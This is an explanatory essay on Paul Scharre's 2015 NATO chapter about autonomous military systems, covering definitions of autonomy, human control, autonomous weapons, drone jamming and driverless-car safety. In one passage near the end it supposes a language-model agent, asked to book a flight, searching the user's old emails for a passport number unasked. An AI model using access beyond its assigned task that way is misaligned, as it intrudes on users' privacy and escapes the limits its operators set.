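# Paul Scharre's "The Opportunity and Challenge of Autonomous Systems" (NATO, 2015)

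## The chapter and the case it put to NATO

"The Opportunity and Challenge of Autonomous Systems" is an essay by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre on what militaries could gain and risk by letting machines perform tasks without human input. It is the first chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), which NATO's Allied Command Transformation published for defence policymakers. The book has thirteen chapters by lawyers, engineers, scientists and serving officers. Scharre's chapter runs from page 3 to page 26, including six pages of references, and he meant it as a preface to the others. He first argues that NATO needs to hurry, then discusses what autonomy is, how much of it belongs in the use of force, and how people and machines should share the work of fighting.

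### The volume and its author

Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, is the NATO command that develops future capabilities. In 2013–14 it led the work on autonomous systems within the Multinational Capability Development Campaign, a joint programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. Seven nations contributed to this work, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. The Netherlands also did a substantial share, although it was formally an observer. The team ran separate studies of definitions, law, ethics and human factors, military operations, and technology. In October 2014, Kuptel and Williams turned the findings into policy guidance in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*.

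General Jean-Paul Paloméros, then head of the command, traces the book to this study in his foreword. The book does not state NATO's position, because each contributor is responsible for his or her own chapter, according to a notice at the front. In the preface, Brigadier General Henrik Sommer credits the first volume in the series, on a different subject, with influencing American doctrine. He predicts similar success for this book but gives no evidence that it changed policy.

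Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013. There he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Few governments had published a comparable policy when Kuptel and Williams surveyed the field in 2014, so Scharre had helped write the main official text on the chapter's subject. By 2015 he was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he directed a programme on future warfare.

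Parts of the chapter were already in print. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain autonomy in nearly the same words in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS working paper from February. They took that passage from a forthcoming article by Scharre, apparently *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), which came out a few days later. The NATO chapter came later, since Scharre cites the working paper in it and mentions a UN meeting of April 2015 as already over. He and Horowitz wrote the working paper to clarify terms and describe existing weapons, and for NATO he added advice on what to do. He gave the US Senate much the same advice that November in his testimony, *Future of Warfare* (2015), and in 2018 he published *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons.

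### What militaries stand to gain

Scharre says autonomous systems will give forces greater range, persistence, mass, coordination and speed. A robotic aircraft has no crew to tire, so it can go further and stay longer, which matters more as enemies acquire accurate long-range missiles. Commanders can also send it on missions too dangerous for a person. If it can operate by itself, it remains useful when the enemy jams its radio link. Coordination and speed come from software that sorts through data and shortens the time between noticing something and acting on it. Scharre writes that automation will in some cases remove people from that process altogether, which he worries about later in the chapter.

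Scharre argues that autonomy can give a force more mass, meaning more vehicles, without more personnel. Under remote control, one person flies one aircraft from the ground, so twice as many aircraft need twice as many pilots. Once the aircraft handles its own take-off, route and landing, the person only has to set the goal. If each vehicle then needs attention for, say, a tenth of the time, one person can look after about ten. Scharre calls this the swarm paradigm, in which one person controls many vehicles "at the mission level". Kuptel and Williams describe the same change, in which operators give goals instead of detailed instructions and "system managers" run whole swarms.

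Scharre doesn't mention that his arithmetic works only if the vehicles need help at different times. Under attack, they may well all need it at once. The number of vehicles per person that a military can count on therefore depends on how well the vehicles operate without help in the worst few minutes of a mission, which is a much harder standard than average performance.

Scharre explained more fully why numbers matter in his Senate testimony. The unit cost of American ships and aircraft had risen for decades, he said, and the United States had bought fewer and better ones. That trade was tolerable against enemies with unguided weapons, but it is dangerous against an enemy with precise missiles, which can concentrate its fire on the few targets in a small fleet. He wanted large numbers of cheap, expendable vehicles that coordinate with one another.

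By 2018 this was still mostly experimental. In a talk on *Army of None*, Scharre described watching researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California work out how ten small Styrofoam drones might fight ten others. He also showed the X-47B, an experimental Navy aircraft that had landed on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in the air without a pilot. The Navy had retired it by then. It is also uncertain whether swarms will be cheap. Kuptel and Williams left cost savings off their list of benefits because they found very little rigorous analysis to support them.

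### The argument for urgency

Scharre expects some officers to prefer a "go slow" approach. His case against it comes down to this:

1. Most of the money driving autonomy forward is commercial.
2. The core of the technology is software, which friends and enemies alike can copy and modify.
3. Militaries develop and buy weapons on cycles of 20 or 30 years, far slower than the technology changes.
4. In past military revolutions, knowing how to use a technology mattered more than inventing it first or owning the best version.
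5. So NATO should experiment now, shorten its buying cycles and look for the best uses before others find them.

Scharre supports the point about money with forecasts that annual spending in 2018 would be $7.5 billion on military robotics and more than $43 billion, nearly six times as much, on commercial and industrial robotics. He adds that the world invested almost $3.8 trillion in information technology in 2014, more than double all military spending. These figures show the scale of commercial investment better than its relevance, because industrial robotics includes factory arms bolted to the floor and most spending on information technology has nothing to do with vehicles that steer themselves. But Scharre's underlying claim is modest and requires only a fraction of that spending to be relevant. He argues that commercial demand makes sensors, processors and navigation units smaller and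 cheaper, and that militaries then buy them.

Scharre's most striking example is a $750 hobby drone that anyone could order online. It could take off, land, fly a programmed route and follow a moving GPS beacon by itself. By his account, this gave it more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military aircraft that crews flew by remote control. The comparison is fair as a measure of which flying tasks each aircraft performed alone, but it is a poor guide to which is more useful in war. The hobby drone depended on GPS and was not designed to withstand jamming. In the 2018 talk, Scharre mentions that Russia had been jamming the links of American drones in Syria. Commercial autonomy lets a military start cheaply, but much of the remaining work is specific to war.

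On procurement, Scharre quotes the general in charge of the US Air Force's combat aircraft, who complained that the specification required the F-22 fighter to fly with computers too old for a child's games console. In the Senate testimony, he cites the B-52 bomber, which had been in service for 60 years, and an aircraft carrier whose keel the Navy was laying that year and which would serve until 2070. He calls such purchases bets that war will stay much the same for decades.

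The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. Scharre's example is the blitzkrieg, which required doctrine, organisation and training as well as tanks, radios and aircraft. It is a good example, though one chosen from the successes. His testimony includes a less favourable one. Britain used the early Maxim machine gun to devastating effect in its African conquests, then met an enemy with machine guns on the Somme and lost 20,000 men killed in a day. A weapon stops being an advantage once rivals have it too, and the same ought to hold for a clever way of using it, which rivals can watch and imitate. Scharre partly concedes this near the end of the chapter, where he writes that no innovation leaves its user invulnerable for very long. If so, the lead he wants NATO to win would be real but short, and the stronger reason for haste is defensive, because others will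 have these machines whether or not NATO does.

Events have supported that defensive reason, as the technology has spread much as Scharre said it would. By 2018, he counted at least 90 countries with drones and 16 with armed ones, and the Islamic State was attacking American troops with crude armed drones it had built itself. The war in Ukraine has since made cheap drones, many assembled from commercial parts, an everyday weapon on both sides. The spread of drones does not prove the separate claim that whoever finds the best use first keeps an advantage for long.

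### Trust and the driverless car

Scharre takes soldiers' reluctance to adopt automation seriously. He writes that people in combat prefer a less capable weapon that always works to a new one that sometimes fails. Automation also requires them to hand over tasks they used to do themselves. New systems often work badly at first, and one failure can destroy trust that took years to build.

Scharre uses self-driving cars to show how hard trust is to win. Human drivers killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, while self-driving cars had covered "nearly three-quarters of a million miles" without an accident, yet adoption was cautious. Scharre thought this was because even if the machines were far safer overall, they would sometimes fail where a person would have coped, and people would dwell on those cases.

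The evidence available in 2015 supported little of this. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 30,000 deaths come to about one per hundred million miles. The accident-free record covered 750,000 miles, less than a hundredth of that distance. A car as deadly as the average human driver would almost certainly have driven those 750,000 miles without killing anyone, so the record was almost no evidence of lives saved.

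Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now provides a much better test. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 360 times the distance Scharre had to go on. In an independent comparison with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, on a small sample, Waymo did slightly worse than people. The company's own figure for injury crashes is an 82% reduction, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have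 had, as quoted in *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those two numbers imply that Waymo's cars were still in about 185 such crashes, so their record is no longer spotless, but the case for them is far stronger than it was when Scharre wrote.

The failures also occurred. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted them in California once that year.

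Two recalls followed within days, covering 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from those incidents but was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned hand signals. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had already updated the software to address that problem.

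This is close to what Scharre predicted. A person who sees cones and workers, or an officer who has stepped behind a truck, usually understands what is happening. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association recently made a complaint about public attitudes similar to Scharre's. Responding to the crash study in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objected that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the toll of human driving.

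Still, California was responding to mistakes that continued after attempts to correct them, rather than dwelling on rare failures. The cars kept entering construction zones after an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations under federal investigation came after Waymo sent out an update to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Unlike a single human driver who misreads a closed lane, a fleet that shares its software can repeat the mistake anywhere, and an excellent average does not show that the engineers have found the cause. The regulator also halted only freeway rides, and Waymo's cars went on carrying passengers on city streets.

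The problem is harder for a military on both counts. An enemy who discovers that every drone in a swarm makes the same mistake will provoke that mistake on purpose. And no armed force can collect 271 million miles of ordinary wartime experience before it decides what to rely on, so it has to use trials instead. Scharre's advice here is sounder than his talk of urgency might suggest, because he mostly asks for experiments, prototypes and repeated revision by engineers and soldiers working together. A force can do all of that quickly and still wait for the results before it hands a task over to an autonomous system.

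## Three meanings of "autonomy"

Scharre defines autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. That covers both a Roomba, the household robot vacuum cleaner, and the Terminator, and people who discuss "autonomous robots" may have either in mind. Scharre thought it was a mistake to resolve this ambiguity in the usual way, by grading machines on how much autonomy they have, because "more autonomous" can mean three different things, and a machine may have a lot of one and little of another.

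### The trouble with levels

The best-known scale is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which Williams reprints in the next chapter of the NATO book. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests a course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

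Williams collects several rival scales, which define the same level differently. At level 4 on Sheridan's scale, the computer only makes a suggestion. At level 4 on the US Navy's six-level scale, the machine acts by itself under supervision. On a scale for drones by the Air Force researcher Bruce Clough, a level 4 aircraft can adapt to its own faults, and on a NATO industry group's scale, a level 4 machine learns and modifies some of its own rules. Some of these scales measure who is in charge, and others measure how clever the machine is. Williams also notes that the numbers are only labels, so a machine at level 6 isn't twice as autonomous as one at level 3.

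Agreeing on one scale would not have solved the problem. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives a deeper reason for dropping levels. Sheridan's levels described the interaction between a person and a computer at a given moment, but developers treated them as a scale of progress for a whole vehicle. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and the division of work between person and computer differs between functions and changes during the mission. A drone may follow its route alone while a person studies the pictures from its camera, and no single level describes both. The Defense Science Board also thought that focusing on levels drew programmers' attention to the computer and away from the screens and tools its operators needed. It wanted designers to decide which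 functions go to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user.

Scharre cites the board for support, but it considered the whole effort to define autonomy, not just the use of levels, a waste of time and money. That objection would count against his three dimensions too. The best reply is that the board was advising people who buy and build machines, who can manage without a definition, while diplomats negotiating limits on autonomous weapons need one.

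### The three dimensions

The first dimension is the command relationship between human and machine. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person before it continues. Scharre calls this semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which makes it human-supervised. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts by itself and nobody can intervene, and people call it fully autonomous. These categories are close to a shortened version of Sheridan's scale, which also runs from human approval to human veto to no human say.

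The second meaning is the sophistication of the machine's decision making. "Automatic" machines respond to their surroundings simply and mechanically, like a tripwire. "Automated" machines follow more complex rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could predict directly from the code. Scharre's example is a robot that taught itself to walk. He admits that these categories have no clear boundaries and people will disagree about particular machines.

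The third meaning concerns the task the machine performs. Scharre considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming that task. The table applies all three meanings to machines he mentions.

| Machine | Command relationship | Sophistication | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toaster | Out of the loop once started | Automatic | Heating bread |
| Landmine | Out of the loop once armed | Automatic | Exploding under whoever steps on it |
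| Learning thermostat | On the loop while someone is home, out of the loop when the house is empty | Autonomous | Setting a house's temperature |
| Driverless car | For driving, on the loop if someone aboard can take over, otherwise out of it; a person chooses the destination | Automated in the 2015 chapter, autonomous in *Army of None* | Driving to a destination |

Scharre compares a toaster with a mine. Both work by a simple switch and leave the human out of the loop, so a scale of either control or cleverness would rate them the same. They differ only in their task, and therefore in the consequences of a mistake. A person standing in the kitchen can stop the toaster, but the two still match when the kitchen is empty, so his argument holds. In *Army of None*, Scharre himself treats his Roomba as supervised when he is home and fully autonomous when he is out. The command relationship thus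 depends on where the people are as well as on the machine's design.

The example of the car shows why Scharre calls it meaningless to ask when "full autonomy" will arrive. There is always another task that a machine could take over. A car that does all the driving still goes where a person sends it. If software also chose the destination, someone would still have decided to own the car and switch it on. The question can be answered once someone names the task. For example, cars already carry passengers across a city without a human driver.

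### How independent the dimensions are

Scharre says the three dimensions are independent, and they can certainly vary separately. A chess program stronger than any human may only advise its human partner, while a mine with no intelligence acts alone. Making a machine more intelligent does not by itself give it more tasks.

The command relationship and sophistication can each be judged only for a particular task, so the three meanings are not independent in the stricter sense. In a driverless car, whether a person is in the loop differs between braking and choosing the destination. Similarly, a car's airbag is far simpler than its steering software. A more accurate picture is a list of tasks, with the command relationship and sophistication recorded for each.

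Scharre himself soon made nearly the same point in a speech to diplomats in April 2015, published by CNAS as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). He called the task "undoubtedly the most important" dimension of autonomy. He told the diplomats to ask, for each task, whether a person performs it, a machine performs it under supervision, or a machine performs it with nobody able to intervene.

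The scheme also has no separate category for limits on a weapon's operating time, search area and permitted targets. In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2018), Scharre says he thinks of autonomy as freedom in these three respects, and he expects militaries to be more comfortable with weapons that have less of it. Suppose two missiles run the same software and nobody can recall either, but one searches a small area for ten seconds and the other searches a whole coast for hours. Their rows in the table would be identical unless the task description included those limits.

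### Williams's narrower definition

Williams would like to eliminate the phrase "autonomous system" because, in military usage, a system normally includes its crew, control station and radio links. A Predator drone has nobody on board, but it needs a large team on the ground, so the system as a whole is manned. Since eliminating the phrase is impractical, he proposes "autonomous functioning in a system" instead. Up to this point he and Scharre agree, as both attribute autonomy to functions rather than to whole machines.

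They differ over which functions qualify. Williams defines an autonomous function as one in which the machine completes a task without human intervention through "the interaction of computer programming with the external environment". Its behaviour may include reasoning, adapting to the unexpected, directing itself or learning. He says automated functions also run without intervention, but have fixed inputs, rules and outputs and are largely predictable. He concludes that most of the defence systems then labelled autonomous were automatic.

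A tripwire mine fails this test, since it has no program and only one response. By Scharre's command relationship, though, it counts as fully autonomous because nobody can call it off. A harder case is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which circles over an area in search of a target and then flies into it. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* says the Harpy can hunt for radars for up to nine hours and attack them without supervision. The paper still classes the weapon as automated and predictable, because the Harpy can't change its rules and strikes only within an area and a radio frequency range that an operator has set. This predictability is limited, since the operator knows what sort of object the Harpy will hit, but not which one or who will be next to it.

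The case for defining autonomy by the command relationship is that an officer responsible for a machine, and anyone in its path, needs to know whether a person can still stop it. Being crude doesn't make a machine safer if nobody can stop it. Williams accepts much of this, writing that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate.

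The reason to prefer Williams's usage over one that covers both toasters and self-learning aircraft is that machines that adapt are harder to test. Engineers can check fixed rules against the situations they expect, but a machine that adapts may do something in service that it never did in trials. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) raise a related legal concern in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires states to review new weapons, but a weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one the reviewers examined.

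Both considerations matter, and a defence ministry can assess both. It can ask who can stop each function and how well anyone can predict it, without using the word "autonomous".

### What became of the scheme

Three years later, in *Army of None*, Scharre kept the three dimensions but put the task first and sophistication last. He also redefined the scale of sophistication so that "autonomous" describes goal-oriented machines, which have some freedom in how to reach a goal the user sets. The driverless car therefore moved up from "automated" to "autonomous". He adds that the line between the two words is "principally in the mind of the user", because people call a machine autonomous until they understand it.

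Scharre's example is his own Nest learning thermostat. He set it to 70°F (21°C) over the internet the night before he and his wife returned from holiday, but they came home to 84°F (29°C). A sensor had detected no movement, so the thermostat had gone back to its energy-saving setting for an empty house, a feature he had forgotten to turn off. The NATO chapter uses the Nest to represent machines whose behaviour nobody can predict from their code, but here a fixed rule caused the surprise. This is awkward for both Williams and Scharre, because a deterministic function can still be unpredictable to the person relying on it. In a 2021 interview, Metis' *Paul Scharre on weapon autonomy and the human role in future warfighting*, Scharre still called the distinction between automatic, automated and autonomous real, in the sense that people use the words for different levels of sophistication, but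 that usage doesn't establish where to draw the lines.

The scheme's most direct success was its adoption by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studied autonomy in weapons in 2017 and compiled data on 381 systems. SIPRI took its short definition of autonomy from Williams and its three categories from Scharre. It organised the work around tasks because both human control and sophistication can vary between functions of the same weapon. SIPRI thus used the scheme as a list of tasks with other properties attached, which is its most defensible form.

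Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions from states and international organisations and found four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose. Scharre counts the command relationship as one dimension of autonomy, but Taddeo and Blanchard treat a machine's autonomy and people's control over it as separate, since a machine that doesn't need human intervention may still be under human control. They call a machine autonomous if it can change its own internal state without another agent's direct intervention, even if it follows fixed rules, whereas Williams would exclude a machine that follows fixed rules. They exclude landmines because a landmine only reacts to a trigger. A landmine also fails Williams's test, but one may call it autonomous on Scharre's command relationship.

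NATO's own definition is closer to Williams's. Under its 2020 terminology, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, an automated system follows set rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system pursues goals within defined parameters by "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". The definition doesn't mention human supervision, and it applies to whole systems, which both editors of NATO's own book had advised against. Taddeo and Blanchard find it too generic, because it leaves open whether the "desired goals" are a government's or the machine's. The word "optimal" is odder still, because it apparently excludes machines that choose their actions badly.

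NATO's official policy text on autonomous systems contains no definition of them. It lists a shared "characterisation" of these systems as something the allies still have to develop. The allies are also expected to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy", so the idea of levels is still in use despite attempts to abandon it. In July 2026, JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, defined a class of aircraft partly by its "mission-level autonomy". Planners evidently find a label for the entire aircraft useful, even though it doesn't specify which decisions the aircraft makes.

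### Agents that choose their own steps

Scharre's scheme works best when someone can list a machine's tasks in advance. That is harder with agents built on language models, which get a goal in ordinary words and work out the intermediate steps themselves. An agent asked to book a cheap flight, for example, may search the user's old emails for a passport number, a task that nobody assigned. The agent's sophistication helps determine which tasks it performs, so sophistication and task, two dimensions that Scharre wanted to keep separate, overlap. Scharre also expected machines to become merely "automated" in people's eyes as they grew familiar. That may not happen with these agents, because even their builders can't trace a learned model's choices the way they can trace a written rule.

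The distinction remains because the people who install an agent still decide what it can access. They can block it from reading the emails or require approval before it pays. In effect, they replace a list of assigned tasks with a list of permitted actions. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies took a broadly similar approach in their joint guidance on AI agents, published in May 2026. According to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, the guidance prioritizes "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency.

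Permissions help less when the important step is a judgement rather than an action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is now part of what makes a weapon autonomous, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. Suppose such software examines a thousand vehicles and shows five to an officer, who approves or refuses each strike. The officer is in the loop for the decision to fire, but nobody is in the loop for the decision to ignore the other 995. Whether a person "chose the targets" depends on how finely one divides the task, and Scharre's dimensions provide no rule for dividing it.

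## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and who should decide

Modern forces already automate much of an attack. A fighter pilot may never see the enemy aircraft, because a computer identifies it from radar data and a missile steers itself to the target. Scharre treats this as ordinary, since the pilot still decides which aircraft to attack. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages (attacks) targets "without a human decision to engage those specific targets". He thought such weapons would be a significant shift, and that the military profession should have the main say over whether to use them.

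### The words "those specific targets"

Scharre's definition is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy he helped to write. Under the 2012 text, which Scharre and Horowitz reprint, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. Read literally, that might cover many ordinary missiles, because a pilot often can't recall a missile after firing it, and some missiles only start looking for their target partway through the flight. The directive avoids this with a separate category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

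Scharre includes that distinction in the main definition. The test is what a person had decided before launch, whether or not anyone could intervene afterwards. He and Horowitz wanted to be explicit because some critics argued that any missile with a seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, was "selecting" targets. They also reserved the word "decision" for people, to keep machine intelligence and free will out of the argument.

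A specific group of targets counts as well as a single target. One American bomb releases several smaller munitions that each home in on a tank. The crew doesn't assign a munition to each tank, but it knows which group of vehicles it is attacking, so the bomb is semi-autonomous. The definition doesn't limit the size of a group, though. Twelve tanks in one field are clearly a specific group and all the tanks in a province clearly aren't, but many cases in between are unclear.

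The directive has changed relatively little. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. The definition of an autonomous weapon stayed almost the same, with "human operator" shortened to "operator". Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the Pentagon also kept the rule that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

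The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 text, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them, with some exceptions. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

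### HARM and Harpy

Scharre and Horowitz test the definition on two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours, and longer if it flies more slowly.

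A HARM crew has to know about a particular radar before firing, because the missile soon runs out of fuel without a target, but a Harpy crew only has to believe that there may be radars in the area. Only the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, even though its seeker may be no more sophisticated than the HARM's. Giving the HARM a more sophisticated seeker wouldn't make it autonomous, which fits Scharre's view that sophistication is separate from human control.

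The figures show why the two weapons are used so differently, but not where to draw the line between them. A missile that could search for twenty minutes would fall between the two, and its classification would depend on what the crew knew when they fired it. Even the HARM has a mode in which crews fire it towards a particular site where they expect a radar to switch on, without knowing that it will.

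Scharre and Horowitz accept that a weapon's classification depends on its intended use as well as its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The drawback is that an outside inspector couldn't tell a weapon's category by examining it, and a commander could change the category in wartime with an order.

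Mines should count as autonomous weapons under the wording of the definition, because nobody chooses which ship or person will set one off. Scharre and Horowitz exclude them because they are simple, stay in place and lie in areas known to those who laid them. But they include the encapsulated torpedo mine, a sea mine that detects a passing ship and releases a torpedo to chase it, which Russia and China had in service. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how freely the weapon can move, which the definition doesn't mention.

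### When the link is cut

Most armed drones depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. At least 30 countries had or were developing armed drones in 2015, and Scharre asks what those countries would program the drones to do if the link was lost. He lists several possibilities but doesn't choose among them. The table applies his definition to each possibility and to a method now common in Ukraine, in which a drone finishes an attack that its operator began.

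| What the drone does without a link | Did a person choose the specific target? | Autonomous weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to base, or only gathers information | No attack takes place | No |
| Strikes a fixed target approved in advance | Yes | No |
| Finishes an attack on a vehicle the operator has locked on to | Yes | No |
| Hunts for moving targets of a certain kind | No | Yes |
| Fires back at whoever fires on it | No | Yes |

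Operators can't recall a drone that has lost its link on the way to bomb an approved bridge, but the drone still counts as semi-autonomous, much like a cruise missile. The bridge may be full of refugees by the time the drone arrives. The definition depends on who chose the target, not on whether the choice is still a good one.

A drone that fires back has a weaker claim to self-defence than soldiers do, because it has nobody on board and is protecting equipment rather than lives. The resemblance to self-defence may still make firing back seem the most acceptable of the autonomous options. The drone also has to identify who fired. Under Directive 3000.09, if an uncrewed vehicle loses its link, a semi-autonomous weapon on it must not engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. That rules out both hunting for targets and firing back, unless the Pentagon has approved it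 as an autonomous weapon.

In Ukraine, the operator typically finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it. Software then tracks the vehicle's image for the last stretch, when jamming or terrain often breaks the link. By Scharre's definition this is a guided munition, because a person chose that vehicle. If the drone loses the vehicle in smoke and hits another, it has malfunctioned but is still a guided munition, because the definition depends on intended use. It would be an autonomous weapon if its programmers had told it to look for another vehicle of the same type. A software update could make that change, and the drone would look the same.

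Jamming gives armies a reason to make the change, because a drone that always goes home when it loses contact is easy to defeat. Campaigners say drones that can strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### Crootof's objection: these weapons are already common

Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral student in law at Yale, gives a much broader definition in her chapter of Williams and Scharre. She calls any weapon system autonomous if it uses "autonomous functioning" in Williams's sense. That includes the Harpy, the torpedo mine and the Guardium, an Israeli robot vehicle that patrols the Gaza border and can drive itself or take remote commands. She excludes only automated weapons, such as a landmine set off by a tripwire.

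On this definition, states were already using autonomous weapons in 2015. Crootof thought they had done so lawfully in places with few civilians, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. This use has legal consequences because customary international law develops from what states generally do and accept as law. She also doubted that the European Parliament's 2014 call for a ban would have much effect, partly because some member states' forces already had the weapons.

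Scharre and Horowitz had argued against this kind of definition in February 2015, before Crootof's chapter appeared. They wrote that defining the term to capture "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong", because it misses what is new about the weapons people fear. If homing missiles counted, autonomous weapons would be almost 75 years old and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". A note in their paper refers readers to a longer article by Crootof. Scharre would presumably also object that her definition doesn't say which function has to be autonomous. A vehicle that drives itself but waits for a person before firing seems to qualify, even though a person still controls whom it shoots.

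These are good reasons to prefer a narrower definition, but Crootof is right that many autonomous weapons already exist. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems that could engage incoming missiles and rockets under human supervision. These systems are autonomous weapons by Scharre and Horowitz's own definition, yet they call them a "notable exception" to the assumption that such weapons generally don't exist. An exception that covers at least 30 countries is too large to leave out of the general claim. Weapons that searched for and attacked targets without supervision were rare. The Harpy was the only loitering munition of this kind that Scharre and Horowitz found in service, and the United States had retired its own unsupervised weapon, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, in the 1990s.

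### Roorda's objection: a person always launches the weapon

Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal researcher who had served as a forward air controller in Afghanistan, makes the opposite objection. In his chapter of Williams and Scharre, he argues that weapons are "never truly autonomous" because people make so many decisions before launching them. In NATO's targeting process, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets. Planners then turn the commander's goals into tasks, investigate particular targets, check that attacking them is legal and match weapons to them. A unit plans and carries out the attack, and others assess the result.

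Roorda thinks the most important decision is the last one that can affect the outcome. This is pulling the trigger of a rifle, the final chance to reprogram a cruise missile in flight, or the launch of a machine sent to find and attack tanks. Whoever makes that decision must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful. If they aren't satisfied, they can reduce the search area, shorten the mission or restrict the types of target. Roorda therefore thinks it is a mistake to demand that the weapon itself distinguish soldiers from civilians, since the law requires lawful results, whether they come from the weapon's abilities or from the way people use it.

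Scharre's chapter does not reply to this, but he could agree that a person always launches the weapon, since he and Horowitz say as much about autonomous weapons, and argue that the difference is in what that person has decided. A HARM crew has decided to destroy a particular radar, whereas a Harpy crew has decided to destroy any suitable radar the weapon finds, which may be next to a hospital.

Roorda's own account of NATO procedure supports Scharre's definition. When an unexpected target appears during an operation, staff must collect more information and get approval before attacking it. No person does this for the radar a Harpy finds, so despite all the earlier planning, the one human decision that Scharre's definition singles out is missing.

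The two are closer on precautions. Roorda wants the person launching a weapon to consider how the situation might change before it strikes, which is much harder over 2.7 hours than over four and a half minutes. He also notes that although a more sophisticated weapon can suit more complex missions, a commander may restrict it more tightly because its responses are harder to foresee. His phrase "never truly autonomous" is a useful reminder of who is responsible, but as a definition it would put a rifle and a Harpy in the same category.

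### What the law leaves to soldiers

Scharre's argument about who should decide begins with the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers, among other things, to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. No rule in 2015 prohibited autonomous weapons as such. A weapon that couldn't recognise civilians would be unlawful in a city but might be lawful against warships on the open sea.

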